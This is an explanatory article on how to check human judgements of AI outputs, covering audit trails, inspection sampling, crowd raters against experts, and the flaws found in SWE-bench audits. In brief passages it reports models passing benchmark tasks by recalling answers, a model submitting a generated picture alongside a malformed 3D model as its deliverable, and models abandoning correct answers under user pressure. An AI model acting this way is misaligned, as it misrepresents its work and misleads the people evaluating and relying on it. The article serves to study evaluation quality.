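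R2's note doesn't show whether R2 looked up the order date or guessed it. The record also doesn't show whether the shop makes exceptions for faulty headphones, which would make the label correct. The manager needs the returns policy to find that out.

### Traceable, properly made and right

The verdict was wrong, although by the evening of 10 June its record already looked complete. Two qualified raters had judged the reply separately, and an authorised person had settled their disagreement and given a reason. An auditor could have traced the verdict to the people who made it and confirmed that they had followed the shop's procedure.

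Records alone can support claims that a judgement is traceable and that people followed the procedure. Somebody has to judge the output again to establish that the judgement was right.

Even as evidence of procedure, an audit trail covers only the steps that leave a record. A log can show that raters R2 and R5 submitted their verdicts five hours apart, but not that they never discussed the reply or consulted a language model. Entries that software records at the time are better evidence than a form that raters fill in at the end of the week, because people filling in a form later tend to remember what they should have done instead of what they did.

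Khan's later system logs every change to the pass marks and labels each recording "Gold", "Verified" or "Pending", so that users of the data can choose how much checking they require. "Verified" means that a reviewer accepted one annotator's work, not that a second person transcribed the call from scratch. A reviewer who reads a plausible transcript may miss a misheard word.

### How many judgements to inspect

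The usual way to check correctness is to have an inspector re-judge a random sample. If a share *p* of all judgements is wrong, the chance that a sample of 300 contains no wrong ones is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, by the same reasoning as for failures that never reach an expert. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

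If the inspector finds no errors in 300 judgements, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its judgements are wrong. For any sample with no errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so 100 judgements give a limit of about 3%. One error in 300 raises the limit to 1.6%, and three errors raise it to 2.6%.

All of this assumes that the inspector is right. An inspector who recognises only some of the wrong judgements will often report a clean sample when the real error rate is higher:

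| Share of wrong judgements the inspector recognises | Upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample of 300 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 75% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 21% | 4.7% |
| None | No limit |

The 21% is the share of errors in medical answers that Cecil and Freedman's raters caught individually, so it isn't unreasonably pessimistic for difficult material. The bottom row describes an inspector who still believes the returns period is 60 days, if the raters' only errors are about late returns. Inspectors can also overturn correct judgements. If they do so 2% of the time, they will report about six errors in 300 judgements even if the raters made none, so a third person should check each reported error.

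A clean sample also guarantees much less about any single rater. If ten raters share the work equally, about 30 of the 300 judgements come from each, and 30 clean judgements are compatible with an error rate of up to 9.5%. The sample has to come from all the judgements, because inspecting only the disputed ones would miss every mistake on which the raters agreed.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested whether language models give up correct answers under pressure from a user. Other models had generated and verified the test items. The researchers inspected all 690 items in the study's major question panels rather than a random sample. Two of them independently checked each item against 12 criteria, without seeing how the tested models had performed. After adjudication, only 462 items passed, so a third of the "verified" items did not meet the researchers' standard.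 A further check removed five of the 462, or about 1%.

### Should the inspector see the first judgement?

An inspector can judge each output blind, or can review the first rater's verdict and correct it if needed. Reviewing seems quicker, but people tend to accept the verdict they are shown.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, studied reviewing in machine translation. Under the method they used, Multidimensional Quality Metrics, professional translators mark each error in a translation and record its type and severity. Riley and colleagues gave translators a set of finished marks to keep, change, delete or add to. The marks came from the same translator, from another translator or from an automatic system, and the translators weren't told which. In this table, the ranges cover the two language pairs, Chinese to English and English to German:

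| Source of the existing marks | Kept unchanged | New marks added per 100 existing ones |
|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 81–83% | 30–41 |
| Another translator | 62–67% | 55–59 |
| An automatic system | 48% | 174–202 |

Translators who reviewed their own work added at least 30 marks for every 100 they had first made, which suggests that a single careful pass misses a lot. Reviewing probably improved the marks. In English to German, two translators working from scratch agreed 57% of the time on which of two translations was better, or that the translations were equal. When both sets of marks had been reviewed, agreement rose to 66%. In Chinese to English it rose from 53% to 57%. Riley and colleagues compared separate groups of translators, so the rise doesn't come from people copying each other, although both groups could still be missing the same errors.

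The researchers also tested whether reviewers trust existing marks too much. In one document per language pair, they planted false errors by marking one or two random words as major errors, using only words that none of three translators had objected to. Reviewers should have deleted nearly all of these. They left 13% unchanged in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German, and one translator left 79%. The typical reviewer did better than these averages, because a few people accepted most of the false errors.

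An inspector who accepted a quarter of the wrong verdicts would be in the 75% row of the earlier table, which is tolerable. But the planted errors were arbitrary, while a real rater usually has a reason for a mistake. A reason such as "Polite, label sent, inside 60 days" is more persuasive than a random mark on a good translation, so inspectors would probably accept real mistakes more often than planted ones.

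Reviewing may not save much time either. Translators who started from automatic marks finished only 12% faster than those who started without them in Chinese to English, and 2% faster in English to German.

Blind re-judging has its own drawback, because a mismatch doesn't show whether the rater or the inspector was wrong. If each independently errs on 5% of replies, a labelling operation that counts every mismatch as the rater's mistake would report nearly double the rater's real error rate.

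It is probably best for the inspector to record a blind verdict first, then look at the rater's verdict and reason, and record a final verdict. Cecil and Freedman's general practitioners worked in this order. The blind verdicts show how often a fresh judge disagrees with the rater, and the comparison helps to settle who was right. The record should keep both the blind and final verdicts, or nobody can tell how often the inspector simply gave way.

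### SWE-bench Verified

A well-documented labelling operation can still approve a great deal of faulty material, as happened with SWE-bench, a benchmark for AI coding. Each task asks a model to fix a reported bug in open-source Python software, and automated tests check whether the fix works. A faulty test will reject good fixes from every model.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a thorough human screening of SWE-bench tasks and their tests. OpenAI's engineers carefully labelled 50 tasks and used them to test applicants for the labelling work. The 93 software developers who took part labelled 1,699 tasks, with three developers assigned to each. They scored from 0 to 3 how underspecified the task description was and how far the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that received a 2 or 3 from even one developer, which eliminated 68.3% of the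 tasks, and selected 500 of the rest. It published the rubric and the developers' individual labels, so anyone can look up how they judged a particular task.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports a second review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

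One of the flawed tasks is to add support for type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a function expects, to a tool that draws diagrams of Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description. A programmer who wrote a good fix and called the function something else would fail. Another task describes one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.

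The developers in 2024 had been asked about this kind of problem, and a single serious objection would have removed the task. So in each of the 82 tasks, all three must have overlooked the flaw or thought it minor. The later engineers had an advantage, since repeated failures by a strong model are a good hint that something may be wrong with a test. But nobody could have found the flaws just by reading the published labels; people had to examine the tasks again.

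The flaws mattered more as models improved. A model that solved every sound task and failed all 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%, so much of the gap between that score and 100% was due to flaws in the benchmark. Some models also passed flawed tasks by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes.

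The 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, but that is a minimum. OpenAI chose to audit tasks that models often failed, which is a sensible way to find tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lenient would mostly be among the other 362 tasks, which models were passing.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before they could use the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34% of the benchmark) to be broken, while a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

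Again the engineers saw only tasks that looked suspicious. Inspecting a random 100 of the 445 unflagged tasks would have let them estimate how many broken ones the filter missed. If all 100 had been sound, there would probably have been at most about 13 broken tasks among the 445.

### What published studies record

OpenAI published far more about its raters than most researchers do. Kunilovskaya and colleagues audited 2,667 labelling tasks and found that researchers described recruitment for 90.4% of them but training for 18.7%, and released the guidelines for only 34.1%. Without the guidelines, a reader can't judge the rubric or tell whether the raters applied it correctly.

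From 2018 to 2025, reports of model evaluations remained less likely than reports of dataset building to mention annotator training, agreement or how disagreements were settled. This is unfortunate because other people will probably examine a dataset when they use it, whereas an evaluation often appears only as a percentage in a table.

A language model extracted these details from the papers. It matched the agreed human answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people matched each other, so individual entries are less dependable than the overall pattern. The audit covered papers that mention human labelling in the title or abstract, which probably makes reporting look better than it is.

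For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed 284 papers that had used people to evaluate longer pieces of generated text. They checked each paper for 20 details and gave credit for any information, however thin. The median paper reported seven details, none reported all 20, and 23% did not give the number of raters. About half included some guidelines, a higher share than in the larger audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, probably because that audit counted only guidelines that readers could obtain. Papers that used human judgements to test automated graders were no better documented than the rest.

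*"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study of papers that trained models on Twitter data. Of the papers with newly labelled data, about three quarters gave some information about who the labellers were, and 55% reported how many there were.

Conferences have tried to improve reporting with checklists. In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics introduced one that asks authors about their data and annotation. Reporting was already improving by then. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial jump afterwards, and progress slowed. Authors fill in such checklists themselves, and Mei and colleagues point out that reviewers rarely verify the answers.

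Even a complete report can contain errors, so its figures still need checking. Mei and colleagues include an example paragraph, based on their own study, to show the details they want other authors to report. In it, their raters agreed on 73% of yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.54. Their methods section gives 81% and 0.51 for the same test on the same five papers. One set of figures is probably left over from an earlier draft. The discrepancy doesn't affect their main findings.

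### Repeating published evaluations

A record meets a more demanding test if other people can use it to run the evaluation again. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, tried to do this with published human evaluations. Fewer than 5% of the 116 suitable papers they found contained enough public information to repeat the work. When they wrote to the authors, 39% replied, but many of those could not help, most often because a graduate student had moved on and nobody had kept the files.

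The researchers had enough detail to continue with 20 papers. They selected six experiments from these and found errors or design flaws in five, some serious enough to make the conclusions unsafe. They found the flaws only because they had the details, and the experiments with no surviving files may have had just as many.

Even a precise description of an evaluation may not be enough for others to repeat it. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) repeated an evaluation of a tool that detects translation errors. The original paper had described the experiment precisely, but the team repeating it could finish only with strong support from the original authors.

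Where repeats have been possible, the results vary widely. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report these four, among others. Each used new raters, in the same number as the original:

| What the raters judged | Raters | Original scores | Repeat scores | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | −0.18 to 0.26 | −0.19 to 0.25 | 6 of 6 |
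| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 4.08 to 4.95 | 3.14 to 4.38 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether a rewrite keeps the meaning | 6 | 70 to 90 | 46 to 75 | 6 of 15 |
| Errors in scientific definitions | 2 | 16%, 33%, 67% | 57%, 51%, 54% | 1 of 3 |

The second group of readability raters was harsher than the first but ranked the systems identically, so a team could have relied on either group to choose between those systems, but not to publish an average score. In the study of rewriting, the system that originally came first came last in the repeat. The definitions are the most worrying case, because whether a definition contains an error is largely a matter of fact, and the raters could look things up. At least one pair of raters must have been badly wrong about the system that scored 16% and then 57%.

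The report also measures how widely scores for the same system vary around their average across 26 experiments repeated between 2023 and 2025. By its rough thresholds, eight of the 26 had good reproducibility, 13 medium and five poor. Experiments with more raters, fewer possible answers and direct comparisons between systems tended to do better. These features weren't randomly assigned, though, so simple questions may explain part of the pattern.

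Averages over many people can be very stable. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), 30 new participants rated 30 of the original items, and the average rating for each item had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the original averages. For another 30 people, who saw slightly different wording, the correlation was 0.97. Such agreement is strong evidence of reliability but weaker evidence of validity, because new raters who follow a faulty rubric will repeat its faults.

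### Records that the law requires

Regulators require some of these records when an evaluation supports a claim they oversee. In the United States, Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers electronic records that companies keep under Food and Drug Administration rules. It requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that log the date and time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record, and changes must not hide the earlier information. A tool that keeps only the most recently saved version would not comply.

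The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to the systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Once these duties apply, providers will need technical documentation that describes how they tested the system and on what data. The documentation must include test logs and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Providers must keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market.

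The shop's support chatbot would probably fall outside both sets of rules. Neither specifies how many raters should judge an output or how many judgements an inspector should check. A company could therefore keep perfect logs of judgements that nobody has checked by judging the outputs again.

### A lone expert's record

One expert can keep nearly the same record in a spreadsheet. The model version, the rubric version and the expert's name are the same for a whole batch, so the expert enters them once. Each reply needs a verdict, a time and a short reason. If the reason takes 20 seconds to write, 100 replies take an extra 33 minutes.

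The most important rule is never to overwrite a verdict. An expert who changes a "pass" to a "fail" should put the new verdict in another column, with the date and the reason. If the head of customer support becomes stricter after judging 40 replies, she can then find the ones she judged by the old standard. Even a rubric of a few lines needs a new version number whenever she changes what counts as a failure.

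The expert cannot independently check her own verdicts, so someone else has to, preferably against the returns policy. A colleague could re-judge all 100 replies in an afternoon. If the colleague finds no mistakes and is right, the shop knows that those 100 verdicts are correct. But it can only be confident that fewer than about 3% of her future verdicts on similar replies will be wrong, and only while her standard and the policy stay the same.

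## Do several ordinary raters match one expert?

The head of customer support costs the shop more per hour than an ordinary rater. If three or four ordinary raters could together judge replies as well as she does, the shop could leave most of the work to them. Researchers have tried this with headlines, stories and translations, with mixed results. Pooling ratings averages out random errors, so it works when each rater can notice what the expert notices, even if unreliably, but it fails when most of them miss the same thing.

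### Simple language tasks

The best-known result in favour of ordinary raters comes from Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*. For five language tasks that experts had already labelled, they collected ten non-expert judgements per item through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small, low-paid tasks.

In one task, six experts and a group of non-experts rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. The researchers correlated each person's ratings with the experts' average, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. One expert, compared with the other five, scored 0.60 on average. One non-expert scored 0.43, but the averaged ratings of four non-experts scored 0.61.

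| What people rated | One expert | Average of ten non-experts | Non-experts needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.46 | 0.68 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.58 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Sadness | 0.65 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Positive or negative overall | 0.76 | 0.84 | 5 |
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.63 | 7 |
| Surprise | 0.46 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Fear | 0.71 | 0.69 | more than 10 |

The figure of four non-experts to one expert is therefore an average over quite different cases. Four people per headline would have been twice as many as needed for anger but less than half as many as needed for surprise.

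The gain from pooling follows from the formula for the effective number of independent judges:

correlation of the average = one rater's correlation × √(effective number of raters)

The published figures fit an average correlation of about 0.33 between the non-experts' ratings. Four non-experts are then equivalent to 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.33) ≈ 2 independent raters, which raises the single non-expert's 0.43 to 0.43 × √2 ≈ 0.61. Any number of non-experts is equivalent to at most 1 / 0.33 ≈ 3 independent raters, so adding more would raise the figure only to about 0.75. Pooling could match the expert's 0.60 only because this limit is higher.

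Non-experts did well on the other tasks too. In one, they read 177 sentences containing the word "president" and chose whether it meant the head of a company, the US president or the head of another country. The most popular answer matched the expert label in all but one sentence, where the expert label was wrong. That sentence was about the Egyptian president, but the expert label was "head of a company". Nine of the ten non-experts chose correctly.

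Snow and colleagues picked tasks they expected non-experts to learn easily. The texts were short, and fluent readers didn't need to look anything up. At the shop, checking whether a reply contains a tracking link is a task of this kind.

### Stories

Judging a story takes more effort. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, compared 200 short stories by people with 200 that GPT-2 wrote from the same prompts. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including coherence and relevance to the prompt. The workers were all in English-speaking countries and had good records on at least 1,000 earlier tasks. Three English teachers rated all 400 stories using the same form.

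| Raters | Coherence, human stories | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human stories | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, one story at a time | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd workers, both stories side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The ranges cover three days on which different workers rated the same human stories. On the third day, the workers' relevance scores would have led a researcher to conclude that GPT-2 kept to the prompt as well as people did. The teachers scored GPT-2's relevance more than a point below that of the human stories.

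Some of the crowd's failure came from haste. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds per story, while the teachers averaged 70 seconds on the human stories and 87 on GPT-2's. A few workers also supplied a large share of the ratings, so one person's habits could affect hundreds of scores. That may be why relevance scores for the same stories fell from 3.71 to 3.46 between the second day and the third. The drop was over three times what would be expected from chance if all the ratings had been independent.

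The rest of the gap is harder to attribute to expertise, because the teachers also had more practice. Each teacher rated 400 stories, and they said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale. Most crowd workers rated only one or two, and different workers rated the human and GPT-2 stories. When workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story together, they could tell them apart, though less clearly than the teachers. A labelling operation could give ordinary raters much of this advantage through a calibration round.

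Experts were not much more expensive here, either. Rating 200 stories cost $144 with crowd workers and $187.50 with the teachers. Three other teachers, hired through a freelance website for $262.50 per 200 stories, also rated the human-written stories clearly higher.

### Translations

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, offer a cleaner test of expertise because professionals and crowd workers used the same scale. They took translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual competition for translation systems. For each of two language pairs, they chose ten sets of translations, two or three by people and the rest by machines. One group of professional translators marked every error. Crowd workers and a second group of professionals scored each segment, usually a sentence, from 0 to 6.

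Ten sets of translations make 45 pairs. The next table shows how many of these pairs each group put in the same order as the professionals who marked errors, based on the published rankings. Guessing would match the professionals on about half the pairs.

| Who judged | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Other professionals, scoring 0–6 | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |
| Crowd workers, scoring 0–6 | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
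| The competition's own judges | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |

In Chinese to English, both groups of professionals ranked the two human translations first and second, while the crowd workers ranked a machine first and one of the human translations seventh. The crowd workers' average scores were so close that the order of the middle places may be due to chance. But with 2,000 segments per system, chance is unlikely to explain why their scores didn't show the lead that the professionals gave to the human translations.

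The crowd did much better in English to German, where it beat the competition's own judges, a mixture of researchers and translators. Those judges supplied fewer than one rating for every two segments and judged different documents for different systems. Knowledgeable raters can evidently produce a poor ranking if they don't judge every system on the same documents.

Crowd workers may undervalue free translations, as one English-to-German example suggests. Linguists had reworded an existing translation as freely as they could without changing its meaning. Professionals ranked the result third, above every machine translation. Crowd workers ranked it fifth, behind two machine translations, and the competition's judges ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. If most raters share that preference, adding more raters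 makes the wrong ranking more certain instead of correcting it.

Better models probably make such shared mistakes more common. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting crowd workers had tested older, weaker translation systems. Anyone can spot a garbled sentence, but once the sentences are fluent, the remaining faults are in the content. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites evidence that crowd workers judge a text more by its form. Even the teachers scored GPT-2's stories as grammatical as the human ones. The shop's headphones reply is also well written, and a rater who doesn't know the returns policy won't see its fault.

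### Who wrote the answer key?

Snow and colleagues judged non-experts by how well they matched experts, which gives experts an advantage because, as with gold items, any mistake in the experts' labels counts against whoever gets the item right. The researchers found the error about the Egyptian president because they had only one mismatch to investigate. If there had been 300, they might well have counted them all against the non-experts.

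The translation study has the same weakness. Its reference standard was the errors marked by one group of professional translators, and a second group of professionals matched it almost perfectly. That is good evidence that translators share a standard, but they may also share a professional taste that ordinary readers don't have. The translators did not know which translations were by people, so they were not favouring work they knew was by colleagues.

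Karpinska and colleagues relied less on expert opinion, because they knew which stories GPT-2 had written and assumed the human ones were better on the whole. That assumption was safe for GPT-2 but would be much less safe for a current model.

The fairest test compares the expert and the raters against a standard that neither controls. The shop could take 50 correct replies, insert a breach of the written returns policy into 20 of them, and count how many the head of customer support catches and how many three ordinary raters catch together. It should give everyone the policy first, because otherwise the test would mostly measure who had already read it, a difference the shop could fix with a one-page handout.

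### One assessor per search topic

Search-engine researchers have relied on single judges for decades. Their test collections contain documents, a list of topics such as "do goldfish grow", and an assessor's judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. A search system scores well if it ranks the relevant documents near the top. According to *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025), often only one assessor judges each topic, partly to save money and partly because earlier studies found that this was good enough.

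The most influential of those studies is by Voorhees (1998), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the TREC search evaluations. Three assessors independently judged documents for each topic. The overlap between two assessors' judgements was only about 0.4, where 1 would have meant complete agreement. Voorhees then ranked the same search systems using different assessors' verdicts and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

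tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average Kendall's tau between system rankings was 0.938, according to NIST's summary slide *Consistency*, so about 97% of pairs of systems stayed in the same order when the assessors changed. Parry and colleagues cite a lower figure for the same study, 0.890, which corresponds to about 94%.

Rankings can stay stable despite so much disagreement because the same assessor judges every system on a given topic, which largely cancels out differences in severity. An assessor with an unusual idea of a topic may favour one system, but assessors with unusual ideas of other topics may favour different ones.

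In a similar test on question answering, adjudicating disagreements changed the ranking of systems little, and only slightly more than swapping one judge for another. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports an average tau of 0.956 between rankings from one judge per question and rankings from adjudicated verdicts, and 0.963 between rankings from two sets of single-judge verdicts.

These results are weaker support for a lone expert than they may seem. Each topic had one official assessor, but Voorhees's study had 14 assessors in total, according to NIST's *Experiment 1*, so their individual quirks could partly cancel out across topics. If the head of customer support judges all 100 replies, no other assessor offsets her quirks. If she dislikes long replies, for example, she will penalise the wordier chatbot on every question.

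It also matters who the assessor is. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared three kinds of judge: experts who had written the search topics, experts in the same kind of task who had not written them, and people who were neither. Agreement between the groups was low, and the systems' scores and rankings showed small but consistent differences. They concluded that the non-experts might be able to replace experts, with some caution about the rankings, but preferred the topic writers. Besides knowing the subject, the topic writers knew what they had wanted to find. Similarly, a customer can judge better than the shop's staff whether a reply answered what the customer meant to ask.

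### Stable rankings and shifting scores

Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's test on a collection from 2019. Its 43 topics are search queries with no description of what the searcher wanted, and assessors grade short passages on four levels instead of two. Eight search researchers took part, and two judged each topic.

Agreement with the original assessors was poor, with a kappa between 0.11 and 0.19 on the four grades and about 0.3 when the researchers reduced them to relevant or not. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the query. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", a query about a speech disorder, one person imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect, and the other imagined someone with medical training who already knew the definitions. An introductory passage could be very useful to the sibling and useless to the medic.

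The ranking of systems nevertheless correlated with the original, with an average tau of 0.897. The systems' absolute scores generally fell, so whether a system reached a given score would have depended on who judged it.

Some systems also moved significantly in the ranking, particularly those that used large language models or had learned from them. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on the same collection have fitted some systems to the original assessors' opinions. To see how much room for real improvement was left, they scored the new human judges against the original verdicts, as if the judges were search systems. The best combination of the new judges' judgements scored 0.81 out of 1, and the best existing systems scored between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 might be better at predicting one assessor's opinions than at finding what other people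 want.

The same could happen at the shop. If engineers revise the chatbot 50 times and keep the changes the head of customer support likes, her approval will keep rising after customers have stopped noticing any improvement. Having someone new judge a few responses would show whether the later revisions helped anyone else.

### How often experts agree with each other

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) reports how often experts in two professions agreed with each other when judging language models' answers. Ten dietitians each compared 25 pairs of answers to nutrition questions, and ten clinical psychologists did the same for mental health. One answer in each pair came from GPT-4o and the other from the older GPT-3.5. The dietitians agreed on the better answer 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%, compared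 with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

People often conclude from figures like these that no single expert deserves much trust. But 75% agreement is compatible with quite accurate experts. If each comparison has one right answer and two equally accurate experts err independently, the self-agreement formula, turned round, gives their accuracy:

accuracy = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2 = (1 + √0.5) / 2 ≈ 85%

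By the majority-voting formula, seven independent raters who are each right 70% of the time would be needed to outperform one such expert. But if the raters share mistakes, their majority vote is less accurate than the formula suggests.

The formula does not apply when both answers are defensible. Many of the experts' reasons were about clarity, tone and the right amount of detail. One psychologist preferred a short answer because too much information might worry a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder, while another praised a different answer for being thorough. Other reasons were about safety, such as a warning that an answer had told someone what condition they probably had from a few vague symptoms. A team could accept disagreement about length and still need to investigate every safety objection.

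Szymanski and colleagues also recruited ten lay people per field and had GPT-4 judge the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the lay people 80% of the time in both fields, but with the dietitians only 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. These gaps show that lay people and experts chose differently, but not by how much. Since each choice was between two answers, a lay person and a dietitian must have agreed on between 44% and 84% of pairs. The upper end is higher than the dietitians' agreement with one another, so these figures can't establish that a lay person matched a dietitian's choices less often than a second dietitian would have.

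Experts disagree about longer professional work too. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) has experts from various industries grade models' work, and also uses an automated grader. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* cites GDPval's finding that the grader agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. The grader would look much worse if it were measured against perfect agreement, which human experts don't reach either.

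### When disagreement between experts matters

When the goal is to find failures, disagreement between experts is a reason to add a second expert rather than dismiss the first. If one psychologist reports a dangerous diagnosis and another overlooks it, the team can examine the answer and decide. Several ordinary raters are a good substitute for an expert only when they can see the fault. In one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom and the 3D model it was supposed to show. The picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and malformed. The Center for AI Safety notes that a judge has to open the 3D project to catch this. Someone who could use the software would have found the problem in a few minutes, but ten people who looked only at the picture would probably all have passed it.

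Experts can disagree about many individual outputs and still rank systems in the same order, as the search studies found. Similarly, the teachers who rated stories had an alpha below 0.2 for coherence, yet their averages clearly separated human stories from GPT-2's. But a preference that consistently favours one system, such as the crowd workers' liking for literal translations, could mislead a team. The team can't tell from the level of agreement, high or low, whether an expert has such a preference.

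Disagreement is more serious when a team wants to publish an absolute rate. Two experts who agree on 75% of replies could report identical pass rates, or rates up to 25 percentage points apart, depending on whether their disagreements cancel out. When Freitag and colleagues had six professional translators rate Chinese-to-English translations, the most lenient gave an average of 3.50 penalty points per segment and the harshest gave 6.27, although each rated similar amounts of work from every system. Either translator alone might have ranked the systems soundly, but the published error score would have depended heavily on which one did the work.

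The case against a single expert is strongest when every label has to be right. If two dietitians disagree on a quarter of the pairs, then for each of those pairs, either at least one of them is wrong or there is no right label. A model trained on one person's labels may also learn that person's quirks. In the experiment on headlines, Snow and colleagues trained simple models to predict seven ratings. For five of them, models trained on one non-expert label per headline did better than models trained on one expert's labels. They suggest this was because the non-expert labels came from several people, which diluted individual biases.

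Ordinary raters are a riskier choice for testing an automated grader. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 language models with human judges on 20 datasets. Where people had given scores on a scale, every model agreed with non-experts more than with experts. The two groups mostly judged different material, so some of the difference may be because the non-experts had easier tasks. But Szymanski and colleagues found the same pattern when both groups judged identical answers. GPT-4 agreed with lay people 80% of the time and with dietitians 64% of the time, so a team that tested it only against lay people would have overestimated its agreement with experts.

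## Should a fixed budget buy more outputs or more raters per output?

Suppose the shop can pay for 600 judgements of its chatbot's replies. It could buy one judgement for each of 600 replies or six for each of 100. The number of raters is a separate choice, because six raters can split 600 replies without any two reading the same one.

A team that wants an average score, or wants to know which of two chatbots is better, should usually spend its budget on more outputs and divide them among several raters. Extra ratings of the same output are more useful when the team wants to know how people's opinions of that output vary.

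### The error in an average score

Suppose raters score replies from 0 to 100, and the shop wants to estimate the average score that all suitable raters would give to all the chatbot's replies. Each score has four parts:

score = overall average + quality of the reply − severity of the rater + residual

Here, quality and severity are differences from the average, so either can be positive or negative. The residual covers everything else, such as a slip or a rater's dislike of one particular phrase.

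When someone averages *n* independent values, the variance of the average (the square of its standard deviation) is the variance of a single value divided by *n*. But an expert who judges 600 replies contributes 600 residuals and only one severity. Each part therefore has its own divisor:

variance of the average = output variance / number of outputs + severity variance / number of raters + residual variance / number of judgements

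The square root of the total is the standard error, which is roughly how far the study's average is likely to be from the true average. The formula assumes that the replies and raters are random samples, that the raters share the work equally, and that replies are assigned to raters at random.

Suppose the standard deviations are 20 points for the quality of replies, 5 for severity and 15 for the residual. For one expert who judges 600 replies, the variance is 400/600 + 25/1 + 225/600 = 26.04, and the standard error is √26.04 ≈ 5.1. The table shows the three parts of the variance for this and four other designs.

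| Who judges what | Outputs | Severity | Residual | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, 100 outputs | 4.00 | 25.00 | 2.25 | 5.6 |
| One expert, 600 outputs | 0.67 | 25.00 | 0.38 | 5.1 |
| Six raters, the same 100 outputs | 4.00 | 4.17 | 0.38 | 2.9 |
| Six raters, 100 different outputs each | 0.67 | 4.17 | 0.38 | 2.3 |
| Sixty raters, 10 different outputs each | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 1.2 |

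Nearly all of the expert's error comes from severity, so reading 500 more replies improves the estimate by only half a point. Splitting the same 600 replies among six raters more than halves the error. The error is larger if all six judge the same 100 replies, because their 600 judgements then cover a smaller sample. Under the formula, judging each output once always gives the smallest error for a fixed number of raters and judgements. More outputs also give the shop more chances to see a rare failure.

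Sixty raters would lower the standard error further, but the shop would have to train them all, and each would judge only ten replies. Dividing the replies unequally raises the standard error. If one of six raters judges half of the 600 replies and the others judge a tenth each, it rises from 2.3 to 2.9.

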